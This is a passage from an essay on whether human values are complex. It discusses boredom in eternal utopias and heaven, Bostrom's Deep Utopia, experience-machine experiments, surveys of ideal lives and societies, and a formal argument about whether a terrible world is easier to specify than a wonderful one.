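This is positive only if p is less than 1/(1 + b). If a tedious year is nine times as bad as a good year is good, the offer is worth accepting only if you are more than 90 percent sure that your life won't become tedious. But if you can leave as soon as it does, the offer is worth accepting however likely tedium is.

### Must heaven be boring, and are its inhabitants free?

Christians who expect to live forever face the same questions about heaven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that heaven needn't be static, because God might never stop creating new people to love and new realms to experience. This endless novelty, like the inexhaustible desires, would let someone with a fixed character stay interested.

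Believers can also give an answer that concedes more to Williams. They can say that people are not yet fit for eternity and might even make heaven hellish, so God first has to teach them to love properly. On this view, people's lives become more joyful as they care more about others. Williams would ask whether the transformed person is still the same individual. A believer can reply that selfishness isn't essential to anyone, so people can lose it and remain themselves. That sounds right about selfishness, but it is harder to say whether a tendency to tire of things is also a flaw or comes with having particular interests.

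If union with God is the highest good, as Christians typically believe, heaven may be acceptable forever without many separate attractions. So even a satisfactory answer to the boredom problem wouldn't show whether human values are complex.

Freedom raises a different difficulty, because if people in heaven can do wrong, it may not stay perfect, but if they can't, they may not be free. The philosopher Eric Reitan argues that sinners in hell who remain free forever have endless opportunities to repent, so we can be as confident that they will all repent as that a fair coin will land heads at least once in a trillion tosses. The same reasoning seems to imply that heaven would eventually lose all its residents. If a resident has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong each year, regardless of earlier years, their chance of lasting ten million years is about 1 in 22,000. Reitan avoids this result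 by relying on the Christian doctrine that the saved stay saved.

In "Is There Freedom in Heaven?" (1999), the philosopher James Sennett suggests that people form their own characters through free choices on earth. In heaven those characters rule out doing wrong, but people still act freely because they formed the characters themselves. In a weaker version of this idea, wrongdoing always remains possible but becomes less likely over time. If each person's chance of going wrong is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, their chance of ever going wrong is at most 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 percent. At least 80 percent of people would therefore probably never do wrong, even though they always could.

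Sennett's answer would not help a utopia whose designers chose the residents' characters. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man about to jump off the Empire State Building. God could interfere with his freedom by changing his mind, or by letting him jump and then making him float to the ground. Similarly, the rulers of a utopia could make people who never want to open the door, or they could lock it.

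### Boredom and purpose in *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would live for if they had no practical problems left. In his description of the book, he calls this world "post-instrumental", because human effort has no practical use, and says that human nature would be fully malleable. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton writes in his 2024 review that Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still fill their lives with hobbies, art, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, many leisure activities become pointless too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their body overnight, or to study if a machine could edit new skills into their brain.

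People who could alter their own minds could remove the feeling of boredom, but Bostrom distinguishes being bored from having a boring life. He takes an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a character, Peer, has altered his mind so that he loves carving table legs. Peer is still delighted after making more than a hundred thousand of them, but his life seems very boring.

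Bostrom has several suggestions for people who want their lives to be interesting, not just feel interesting. According to Astral Codex Ten, he isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate, but he says that if they did, they could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to enjoy finer distinctions. In Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests that very long-lived people might save some mysteries for later, as people now save bottles of champagne.

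Bostrom also thinks some pleasures don't need to be interesting. Your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as the one you had a century earlier. Fischer makes a similar point about repeatable pleasures. Bostrom adds that a society no longer able to develop might resemble a kaleidoscope, with endless new patterns inside fixed limits. A locked-in utopia might do no better than that, but such a life doesn't sound intolerable.

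Purpose may be harder to provide, because some people want their efforts to make a real difference. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that redundant people couldn't meet this condition, but asks why it isn't enough for them to love and appreciate the good around them. Hammerton finds this plausible but complains that Bostrom never says how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. That question arises only for people who value meaning separately from pleasure, which hedonists don't.

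### Does removing boredom answer the worry?

That depends on what is wrong with boredom. If it is bad only because of how it feels, removing the feeling solves the problem. *Utopic Nightmares* argues that boredom was useful to our ancestors but might not be useful in a utopia. It also points out that people already manage their emotions, for instance by avoiding company that makes them miserable.

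Williams had considered this idea, and thought that boredom could be almost like a perception of how little your surroundings offer you. If you could no longer feel it, your circumstances would be no better, and you would notice less about them. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* similarly called it "morally repugnant" to alter one's mind to stop caring about learning new things. Yudkowsky goes further and treats the loss of boredom as a catastrophe.

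It is more useful to ask whether you would choose the alteration now, after careful thought, than to ask the altered people, who would be happy even in Peer's workshop. If you would choose it, it answers your worry about tedium. If you would refuse because you care about what you learn from boredom, the proposal assumes without argument that only the feeling matters. Bayesian Investor recalls no clear advice in *Deep Utopia* on how people should use the power to engineer their feelings, only a general presumption that they would use it wisely.

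### Three offers of the same utopia

We could find out whether someone objects to the design or to the eternity by offering them the same utopia on three terms: for a century with an exit, forever with an exit, and forever without one. The exit should lead back to an ordinary life, because people might put up with a mediocre place if the only way to leave was to die, as it was for Elina. The exit should also have a waiting period, because over an endless life even someone with a tiny chance each year of leaving on a whim would eventually do so.

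Anyone who would accept a hundred years in a utopia should normally also accept an eternity there with the option to leave, because they could leave after a hundred years. Someone who accepts the first but refuses the second may not trust themselves to leave at the right time, or may think a good life needs an end. An eternity with an exit also seems better than one without, although the exit could spoil some things even for people who never use it. For example, a lifelong promise might mean less if either person could always leave the world in which they made it.

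| A century, with an exit | Forever, with an exit | Forever, without an exit | What the answers would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | The person objects to the design, or doesn't want to leave their present life |
| Accept | Refuse | Refuse | The person likes the design but wants it to end, or doubts that they would use the exit well |
| Accept | Accept | Refuse | The person wants freedom, or insurance against tedium and mistakes |
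| Accept | Accept | Accept | The person has found a utopia they would accept forever |
| Refuse | Accept | Accept | The person likes the design but dreads having to leave |

Only people who refuse all three offers give evidence that something is wrong with the design. James is a real example of someone who was glad to leave. He was free to go home from Chautauqua whenever he liked and was still relieved to do so after a week, so eternity doesn't explain his relief. To learn whether such a person has complex values, we would have to ask what was missing, add it, and make the offers again. If they kept finding new faults that no single principle explained, that would be evidence that their values are complex.

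People who refuse only the last offer could have very simple values. To find out why they want an exit, we could add a guarantee that they will never wish to leave, because the world will go on suiting them and nobody will alter their minds. Those who then accept wanted the exit as insurance, while those who still refuse probably value the freedom to leave for its own sake. If most people answered this way, the difficulty of describing a world they would accept forever would be much weaker evidence that human values are complex.

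Someone who accepts all three offers is a counterexample to the claim that people always find something they couldn't accept forever. Their values could still be complex, because the utopia they accepted might have taken a thousand pages to describe.

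## What do people choose when asked about ideal lives and worlds?

Most of the evidence so far comes from writers describing their own reactions to imagined worlds. Researchers have also asked thousands of other people about ideal lives. Few of their questions mention a world that lasts forever, but several ask people to make a choice that would last the rest of their lives.

### How much of a good thing do people want?

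Many theories in philosophy and economics assume that people would want as much as possible of anything good if nothing stood in their way. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, tested this by asking people what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence they would choose if they could have any level. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and the second had 6,239 in 27 countries.

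Participants rated their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 (none) to 100 (maximum), and typically chose between 70 and 80, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. Far more people chose the maximum for health than for happiness. The questions about intelligence and longevity had no upper limit, but the answers were still modest. The median ideal IQ was about 130, which roughly 2 percent of people reach. On average, people wanted to live to 90. When they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120.

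At least half of the participants chose to live no longer than 120 years, even if they would not age. Elina Makropulos took much longer than that to tire of everything. But choosing an age in advance is different from wanting to die at that age, and someone who chose 120 might want another decade if they were still healthy at 119.

Hornsey concludes that people have "complex, blended notions of perfection". The answers count against the idea that people always want more of a good thing, but moderate ideals don't require complex values, since they could come from a rule as short as "moderation in everything". Even a hedonist might choose some hardship, believing that pleasure fades without contrast.

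People may have been trading off several goods. Someone who chooses 75 for freedom might think that total freedom would mean losing their security, even though the researchers told them to ignore practical limits. This explanation requires people to have more than one value, but two would be enough.

Participants may also have read the scale in a way the researchers didn't intend. Maximum self-esteem could sound like arrogance, and maximum freedom like a world without laws, so some people might consider 75 the perfect amount. Maximum health means never being ill, which may be why more people chose it. But a misread scale can't explain the answers about IQ and lifespan, because those questions had no maximum. Limited imagination explains those answers better, since 90 years is only a little above current life expectancy and most people have probably met someone with an IQ of 130.

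Modesty is another possible explanation, and differences between cultures give it some support. Hornsey and colleagues classified China, Hong Kong, India and Japan as holistic cultures, whose traditions emphasize contradiction, change and context. People there chose lower ideals than people elsewhere for every personal trait, but not for features of society such as morality, equality of opportunity and national security. Modesty fits this pattern because it would reduce only what people ask for themselves, whereas a habit of avoiding the top of every scale should have lowered their ideals for society too. A sincere belief that a good life includes some darkness would also fit, as long as it applied to lives and not to societies. Collectivism fits less well, because people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are collectivist but not holistic, answered much like people in the other non-holistic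 countries.

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) asked 12,819 people in 49 countries how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with statements about life satisfaction, the most common measure of happiness. Almost everyone (97 percent) thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15 percent chose the highest level. In Germany, 86 percent thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy", compared with under 20 percent in Bhutan.

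This question has its own problem, because a perfect person might not be a satisfied one. Krys and colleagues mention that in Japan, being satisfied can conflict with the value of constant self-improvement. A Japanese participant could therefore give a low answer without wanting to be less happy. Ideals were higher in countries where people were already happier, with a strong correlation of 0.83. People may base their ideals on the lives they know, or societies that prize happiness may be better at producing it.

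Taken literally, the answers suggest that most people are not hedonists, since someone who cared only about happiness would presumably choose the maximum. But respondents didn't have to give up anything for happiness, as they would in the best-known thought experiment about hedonism.

### The experience machine

In "The Experience Machine," a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, and asked whether you would plug into it for the rest of your life. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In his 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everyone else can use one too, and you forget that you ever plugged in.

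He expected most people to refuse and took this as evidence that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. The offer resembles a permanent utopia designed to your taste, except that none of it is real.

Lorenzo Buscicchi reviews the experiments on this question in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. He points out that even if most people prefer reality, it doesn't follow that reality is good in itself. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who doesn't isn't making a mistake. The argument has to be that reality's intrinsic value best explains the preference, so it matters whether something else explains it better.

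In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers asked 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students to choose between reality and the machine in Nozick's 1974 scenario. Sixty-six (84 percent) chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the scenario, such as that the machine might not work properly. Another 9 percent thought it would be depressing to leave the tank every two years, as users do in the 1974 version.

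People may also have refused because of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man tells you that you have been in an experience machine all your life and asks whether you want to unplug.

De Brigard gave different versions of the scenario to groups of 24 undergraduates. Among students told nothing about their real lives outside the machine, 54 percent chose to leave it. That fell to 13 percent among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and was 50 percent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

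The Monaco result is the most interesting because half of the students stayed even though leaving seemed to offer both reality and more pleasure. Something else must have influenced them, and De Brigard thinks it was attachment to the life they knew. The groups were tiny, though, and the difference between 54 and 50 percent is a single student. When Buscicchi describes this experiment, he mentions only the 13 percent figure, which comes from the group that would have had to leave for prison, and this makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was.

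De Brigard still doubts that people refuse the machine because they value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he suggests that risk aversion may also play a part, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

### How much does status quo bias explain?

Weijers tried to answer this by changing Nozick's experience machine scenario in steps, and *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) reports the size of each effect. Reducing distractions such as doubts about the technology raised the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves raised it by another 12.

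In the last step, the stranger, Boris, has already spent half his life in the machine without knowing it, so neither option is the status quo. This change added another 12 points, bringing the share of students who thought Boris should choose the machine, where his experiences would be vastly more enjoyable, to about 55 percent.

If only the last step removed status quo bias, the bias accounts for about 12 points of the original 84 percent who refused. It could account for as many as 24, because people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. But the last step may exaggerate the effect, because in the story Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, which is a reason to choose it even without status quo bias. Around 45 percent still chose reality for Boris.

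The bias may also be partly reasonable. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who stay in De Brigard's machine are holding on to things they value, such as their friends and their home. When Smith emphasized that leaving would mean starting a new life, 71 percent stayed, compared with 59 percent in De Brigard's most similar version. Preferring your own friends to equally pleasant strangers doesn't look like an error. It would also make a utopia harder to design, because even excellent new friends would be no substitute for the old ones.

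Philosophers don't seem to answer these questions much more reliably than anyone else. In *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (2018), Löhr tested whether philosophers were better at ignoring irrelevant details and found that they were only slightly more consistent across scenarios. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of other people imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way.

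### Pleasure, reality and other people

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill in a 2018 experiment. Only 29 percent accepted the machine, but 53 percent accepted the pill. As Buscicchi notes, the pill changes how you feel but not what you perceive, so you would still live in the real world among real people. Anyone who values reality therefore has good reason to prefer the pill, so the increase can't be put down entirely to people fearing pills less than electrodes. More surprisingly, 47 percent refused the pill. They may have wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances, or they may just have distrusted drugs.

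In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 American participants whether they would permanently enter a machine where life was much more enjoyable but where they would meet no real people. They were to ignore any effects on others, and if they refused, they would never get another chance. Of this group, 42 percent chose the machine. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Of these, 68 percent chose the machine.

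Weijers concludes that reality is worth much less to people without their existing relationships. That may be right, but a hedonist would expect the same result, because real life would be very lonely after everyone you loved had left, while the machine offered convincing and improved copies of them. We could separate the two explanations with a version in which the lonely real life was just as pleasant as life in the machine. The 32 percent who still refused are harder for a hedonist to explain, unless they misunderstood the offer or didn't believe it.

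Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed the difference in pleasure by telling 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy in reality and in the machine, and would believe he was in reality either way. Seventy-three chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

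This looks like strong evidence against hedonism, but Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which Buscicchi considers a serious mistake. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and that most of them explained why reality matters in itself. I find that reply fairly good, but Buscicchi has a better objection. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so even someone who is almost sure of it should choose reality if they give up nothing by doing so.

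Rowland's result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much. The earlier story about Boris is more informative about how much, because choosing reality there meant giving up a lot of enjoyment. The students split almost evenly between reality and the more enjoyable alternative. Rowland suggests that many people value reality but value pleasure more, which would also explain why far more of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was life in Monaco. If so, they are pluralists, though perhaps ones who recognize very few goods. Hedonists can reply that such preferences are unreliable guides to what is good.

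### Which utopias do people prefer?

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, studied how ordinary people in Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States imagine an ideal society. Most people's visions fell into one of four groups, which the researchers called Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. How common each group was varied by country, but similar visions appeared across cultures.

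These groups make it more likely that disagreement between people lowered the averages in Karnofsky's survey, since a Primitivist and a Futurist would probably dislike each other's ideal society.

People's values can be complex even though they fall into only four groups, because each group is a rough summary. Two people who both want a green society might disagree about work, religion and how to raise children, and might not accept each other's version forever.

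People also add details that a description leaves out. In *Greens or Space Invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to think about either a Green or a Sci-Fi utopia. People expected the Green one to have other attractive qualities, such as warmth, and those who liked it tended to become more motivated to change society. The Sci-Fi utopia was associated with low motivation. So when people rate a short description, they are partly rating a society they have made up, much as Karnofsky did when he pictured fake smiles in *Walden Two*.

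People who often think about utopias may not be typical, so a utopia they designed could easily leave out something that matters to everyone else. In *Utopianism and Politics*, Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues analyzed seven datasets from 2015 to 2023. In the United States, utopian thinking was somewhat more common among liberals and conservatives than among centrists. In Australia, it was more common on the left.

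*The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (Inglis, 2021) came closer to asking about the long-run future. Inglis objected that Nozick's machine offers much more than pleasure. People inside it can still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy, so someone who plugs in may not be a hedonist. Inglis instead described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high but no virtual world. Only 5.3 percent of participants at a Chinese university said this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve".

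This is close to the first design in the exercise, the world of intense pleasure in which nothing else happens, and it is some evidence that people other than Western philosophers share the usual complaint about that world. But Buscicchi suggests that people may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting, though it is designed to feel wonderful. The question also combines whether the future is good with whether we should aim for it, and someone could doubt that we should aim for a good future because they feared what would happen along the way. Even people who understood the offer perfectly could have rejected it because it lacked one thing, such as friendship, so we can't infer from their answers how much a designer would have to add before they accepted.

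## Is hell simpler than heaven?

The counterpart to Inglis's universal pleasure machine is a machine that keeps every sentient being in constant agony. Very few participants called the pleasure machine a good future to aim for, but some of the others might have changed their minds if it had also supplied real friends, truth, or variety. It is hard to think of anything that could be added to the agony machine to make up for the pain. People usually mean this contrast when they say that hell is simple and heaven is subtle. Writers noticed it long before anyone discussed description length, but explained it differently.

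### Materials for hell and heaven

In *The World As Will And Idea*, an English edition of a book he finished in 1818, Schopenhauer (1909) says Dante found the materials for his hell in the actual world, with its hospitals, prisons, torture chambers and battlefields. But he says describing heaven was an insurmountable difficulty for Dante, because "our world affords no materials at all for this". So instead of describing the joys of paradise, Dante repeats what his ancestor, his beloved Beatrice and various saints taught him there.

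Schopenhauer offers this as evidence that life is mostly suffering. If he is right, hell is easy to describe because we have seen so much of it, and people in a much happier world might find heaven easier to describe. We therefore can't infer from the difference whether we value many things or few. "No materials at all" also seems an exaggeration, since most people can remember some very good days. Schopenhauer discounts such days because he thinks getting what we want only removes a want and leaves us open to boredom.

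George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), surveyed failed depictions of heaven and utopia in a Christmas essay for the weekly *Tribune*. He thought everyone would like to abolish the evils that H. G. Wells abolished in his utopias, such as war, dirt and disease, but doubted that anyone would want to live in those utopias. He found the wise horses that Jonathan Swift admired in *Gulliver's Travels* remarkably dreary. He called heaven "as great a flop as Utopia", but thought preachers and novelists had described hell in convincing detail. When they describe heaven, he argued, they fall back on words like "ecstasy" and "bliss" and hardly try to say what these consist of.

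Orwell suggested that people can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. In *A Christmas Carol*, the poor Cratchit family are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. Overworked people pictured heaven as a place of endless rest, but endless rest would not be a break from anything. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

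This would explain why heaven sounds dull even if people valued only one thing, relief from pain or effort. But eternity doesn't make hell dull, and preachers use it to make hell more frightening. So pleasure would have to depend on contrast in a way that pain does not, and Orwell doesn't explain why. Mill's experience also counts against Orwell, because Wordsworth's poems gave Mill a joy that had nothing to do with struggle.

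Both writers are describing how hard it is to make heaven convincing, not how long an adequate description would have to be. The nine circles and varied punishments of Dante's hell make it vivid, but a reader would refuse to spend eternity in almost any one of the circles, so most of the detail is optional. If the detail in a description of heaven is not optional, that difference is more interesting than the one Schopenhauer and Orwell noticed.

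Orwell advised against describing utopia in detail. He thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and that people could work for peace without knowing exactly what a peaceful world would be like. Respondents to Karnofsky's survey gave high ratings to single features such as "no one goes hungry", which suggests that people find it easier to agree on what to remove from the world than on what a utopia should be like.

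### Pain without company, variety or truth

A more recent argument uses a thought experiment rather than literature. Two people each live alone in an experience machine. One is happy there, with a partner who seems to adore her. But the partner is a program that works out the most pleasing response to whatever she does, and its memories of their time apart are fake. Everyone else's machine runs much the same story. Many people think her happiness is worth much less under these conditions.

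The person in the other machine is in agony. His torturer is equally unreal and does the same thing to him every day. It would be strange to say that his agony matters less because the torturer is fake, or because a million other machines run the same program. The loneliness and repetition might even make it worse.

Some people conclude that it is easier to fill a world with suffering than with happiness. A dystopia can consist of one terrible experience copied many times, whereas a utopia needs room for varied lives and for people who really meet each other. It is debatable how much less happiness is worth without variety and real contact. The students in Weijers's experiment who chose the machine for Boris must have thought that illusory happiness was still worth a good deal. But the argument requires only that happiness be discounted more than suffering, and there seems to be no reason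 to discount illusory agony at all.

You might object that every complicated good has an equally complicated opposite, as friendship has hostility and love has hate. A program that made two robots behave recognizably as friends would probably stay about the same length if you rewrote it to make them enemies.

People who think hell is simpler can accept this, because extreme pain is enough to make a hell, even without hostility. Nearly everyone agrees that extreme pain can be extremely bad, and no equally simple good has the same support. Many people discount even pleasure, the obvious candidate, when it comes from a false belief, such as a man's joy in thinking his wife loves him when she secretly can't stand him.

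"Everyone is in extreme pain" and "make everyone happy" are short only because they rely on what the listener already knows. An exact definition of pain might be as long as an exact definition of pleasure. Hell is simpler only if defining pain is enough to specify a terrible world, while specifying a wonderful one requires defining pleasure as well as friendship, knowledge and any other goods.

The contrast with hell is therefore weak evidence that human values are complex. A hedonist who thinks constant bliss would be wonderful sees no contrast. Someone who wants just two things, pleasure and real friends, will find hell a little simpler than heaven, since pain is enough to ruin a world but a perfect world needs both pleasure and friends. To get a large contrast, we have to assume that a wonderful world needs many separate things, which is close to what the argument was supposed to show.

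The contrast is more useful as evidence against some of the other explanations for why utopias fail. A world of constant agony is permanent and as unfamiliar as any utopia, yet people judge it quickly and confidently. So permanence and unfamiliarity can't always prevent people from judging a world. People may still find bliss harder to imagine than agony because, as Schopenhauer would say, life has given them better material for imagining agony.

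A simple hell would be bad enough to reject forever, but it may not be the worst possible world, because adding betrayal, shame or false hope might make it worse. *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (Tomasik, 2015) quotes O'Brien, the torturer in Orwell's *1984*, who says that pain is not always enough to break someone, but that everyone finds something unendurable. To make the worst world for each victim, a torturer might therefore need to know as much about them as the designer of their personal heaven would.

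### Ten conditions for a good world

An older tradition seems to suggest the opposite. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (II.6), Aristotle says that people can fail in many ways but succeed in only one, which is why it is easy to miss a target and hard to hit it. He is discussing virtue, which he places between too much and too little, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. Leo Tolstoy similarly opens *Anna Karenina* by saying that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If there is only one way to be good, you might expect heaven to be simpler than hell.

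Suppose a world is good if it meets ten conditions, and bad otherwise. The conditions might include that nobody is in severe pain, that friendships are real and that people are free. Each condition either holds or fails, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, of which one is good and 1,023 are bad. In this example, Aristotle is right that there is one way to succeed and many ways to fail.

But you can guarantee a bad world by naming a single failure. If everyone is in severe pain, the world is bad whatever happens to the other nine conditions, and 512 of the 1,024 combinations fit that description. To guarantee a good world, you have to specify all ten conditions, because the world may still be bad if you leave one out.

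"All ten conditions hold" is also a short sentence, but it is useful only to someone who already has the list. For anyone else, you would have to define each condition. If a definition takes one page, you need one page to guarantee a bad world and ten pages to guarantee a good one. More generally, let L₁ to L₁₀ be the lengths of the ten definitions and c a small constant:

shortest guarantee of a bad world ≤ min(L₁, …, L₁₀) + c

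shortest guarantee of a good world ≤ L₁ + … + L₁₀ + c

These are upper limits. The guarantee of a good world could be much shorter if one principle implied most of the conditions, or if some easily described world met all ten. The gap between one page and ten is real only if the conditions are independent and no easily described world meets them all.

The bad worlds in the example are no simpler than the good one. Each world takes ten yes-or-no answers to describe completely, whether it is paradise or a world with freedom and beauty but no friends or knowledge. Hell seems simpler because once we have mentioned the agony, we no longer care about the other answers.

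Nor is the rule for recognizing bad worlds any shorter than the rule for recognizing good ones. If you had a program that answered "yes" for every good world and "no" for every bad one, you could turn it into a program for recognizing bad worlds by swapping the two answers. Writing K for description length:

|K(set of good worlds) − K(set of bad worlds)| ≤ c

The swap works because each set contains exactly the worlds that the other leaves out. If there are also neutral worlds, "not good" no longer means "bad", and one rule could be longer than the other. For example, someone might call a world bad if anyone in it is in agony, good if it meets ten conditions, and neutral otherwise. But if a single rule ranks all worlds from worst to best and its description is long, we need the same long description to find the worst world by this method as to find the best.

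So the defensible claim is that guaranteeing a terrible world takes a much shorter description than guaranteeing a wonderful one, not that badness is a simpler idea than goodness.

Even that claim requires at least one failure to be terrible enough on its own to make a world hell, and the example leaves this requirement out. In the example, a world that meets every condition except the one about beauty counts as bad, but nobody would call it hell. Severe, inescapable pain is the clearest case of a failure that would be enough. The other nine failures might be anything from tragic to slightly disappointing.

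### When the asymmetry reverses

The example assumes that a good world must meet all ten conditions. Suppose instead that meeting any one of them is enough. Then 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations are good, and you can guarantee a good world by specifying one condition that it meets. To guarantee a bad world, you would have to rule out all ten, so hell would need the longer description.

In the cases in between, a good world needs at least k of the ten goods. You can guarantee a good world by naming k goods that are present, or a bad one by naming 11 − k that are absent, because fewer than k can then remain.

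| Goods needed for a good world | Good combinations out of 1,024 | Goods to name as present to guarantee a good world | Goods to name as absent to guarantee a bad world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| At least 7 | 176 | 7 | 4 |
| At least 5 | 638 | 5 | 6 |
| At least 1 | 1,023 | 1 | 10 |

Whether hell is simpler than heaven therefore depends heavily on the standard for a "good" world. Someone who will accept only a world that is flawless forever is in the top row. Someone more easygoing may have the same ten values but be nearer the bottom, where hell is harder to specify than a world they would accept.

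Freedom from agony differs from the other goods in the table because they don't seem able to make up for its absence. Beautiful surroundings and excellent libraries hardly help if everyone is in constant agony. But a barren world is still barren without the agony. So even for a fairly easygoing person, whose other values can all make up for one another, a hell can be described in one line.

Heaven and hell can also both be simple, as long as the good that is enough for heaven excludes the evil that is enough for hell. A hedonist can describe heaven as constant bliss and hell as constant agony, which exclude each other. A Christian might say the same about union with God and permanent separation from God. People who find only hell simple think a short description can be enough to specify a terrible world, but never a wonderful one.

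The number of good combinations also doesn't determine how likely a good world is. If a coin toss decided each of the ten conditions, all ten would hold once in 1,024 tries on average. But a society with a 90 percent chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, would meet all ten about 35 percent of the time.

### Are good things more alike than bad ones?

Aristotle's and Tolstoy's remarks suggest that good things should resemble one another more than bad things do. Koch, Alves and colleagues (2016), in *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, tested this prediction on thousands of words and pictures and found that it held. Koch's dissertation (2016), *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, gives the details. In most of the studies, participants arranged words on a screen, placing them closer together the more similar they seemed. The first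 study used 20 positive and 20 negative words and had 55 participants. The average distance between positive words was 14.5 percent of the screen's diagonal, compared with 19.1 percent between negative words.

Other researchers had chosen those 40 words, so the result might have depended on the selection. In later studies participants supplied their own items. When students listed things they liked and disliked, the average distance was 15.4 percent between the things they liked and 18.8 percent between the things they disliked. This is surprising because people usually know more about the things they like and might be expected to see finer differences between them. In another study, 124 people arranged good and bad events that they had reported daily over a week. The good events were again closer together, at 19.8 percent compared with 21.4 percent, but the effect was much weaker than in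 the studies of words.

Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017), in *Why good is more alike than bad*, explain the pattern much as Aristotle might have, by pointing out that good qualities tend not to be extreme. Koch gives the example of a meal, which can be too hot or cold, too spicy or bland, and too fatty or lean. If each of these three qualities can be too low, right or too high, there are 27 kinds of meal, and only one is right in every way. The modest ideals that Hornsey and colleagues found fit this explanation, although health fits it less well than happiness does.

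Emotion might also explain the pattern, if a brief good feeling makes people overlook differences. Psychologists tested this in five more experiments. In some, they paired pictures of Pokémon with winning or losing money, or with positive or negative character traits. The pictures with good associations seemed no more alike than those with bad ones. In another experiment, positive words still seemed more alike than negative ones, and brief emotions from an outside source made no difference. Emotion may still have a weak influence, but it probably couldn't produce an effect as large as the one in most studies of words.

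In *Is good more alike than bad?*, Jablonska, Falkowski and Mackiewicz (2022) found what looks like the opposite. They invented political candidates and gave each one scores from −10 to +10 on six traits, such as honesty and education. In one of their experiments, 100 people compared either a good candidate with a better one or a bad candidate with a worse one. The candidates in each pair differed by 4 points on every trait. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the similarity of the two bad candidates at 6.24 on average and the two good ones at 5.27.

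This result only just reached statistical significance, but the ratings of individual candidates show a similar pattern. People rated the better of the two good candidates 7.20 out of 10 and the other 4.25. They rated the two bad candidates 1.04 and 0.71, so they had already rejected the milder one and had little room to rate the other lower. When the researchers described candidates in words instead of numbers, people again distinguished between the mostly good ones but not between the mostly bad ones.

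The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The worse candidate in the experiment had the same faults as the bad one, only more of each, so the comparison tested whether people care how far a candidate falls below an acceptable standard (they mostly didn't), not whether there are many different ways to be bad. Jablonska and colleagues suggest that it takes far fewer conditions to make a politician unsuitable than to make one ideal, as in the ten-condition example. They also accept that good options may be more alike than bad ones, and think that people compare good options more carefully because they have to choose between them.

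Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026), in *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, express some of these ideas in a mathematical model. Something is good in the model if your chance of survival is higher when you come into contact with it than when you don't:

value = P(survival with contact) − P(survival without contact)

Most things have several features, so the model needs a way to combine them. Suppose you have a 50 percent chance of survival if you avoid a particular dog. Its temper alone would give you a 20 percent chance, and its soft coat alone a 90 percent chance. Averaging the two gives 55 percent, which is better than avoiding the dog, so the dog is good. Freyer and colleagues instead take the lower figure, which they call the Anna Karenina Principle. That gives 20 percent, so the dog is bad. The ten-condition example follows the same principle, because a world's worst feature determines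 whether the world is good or bad.

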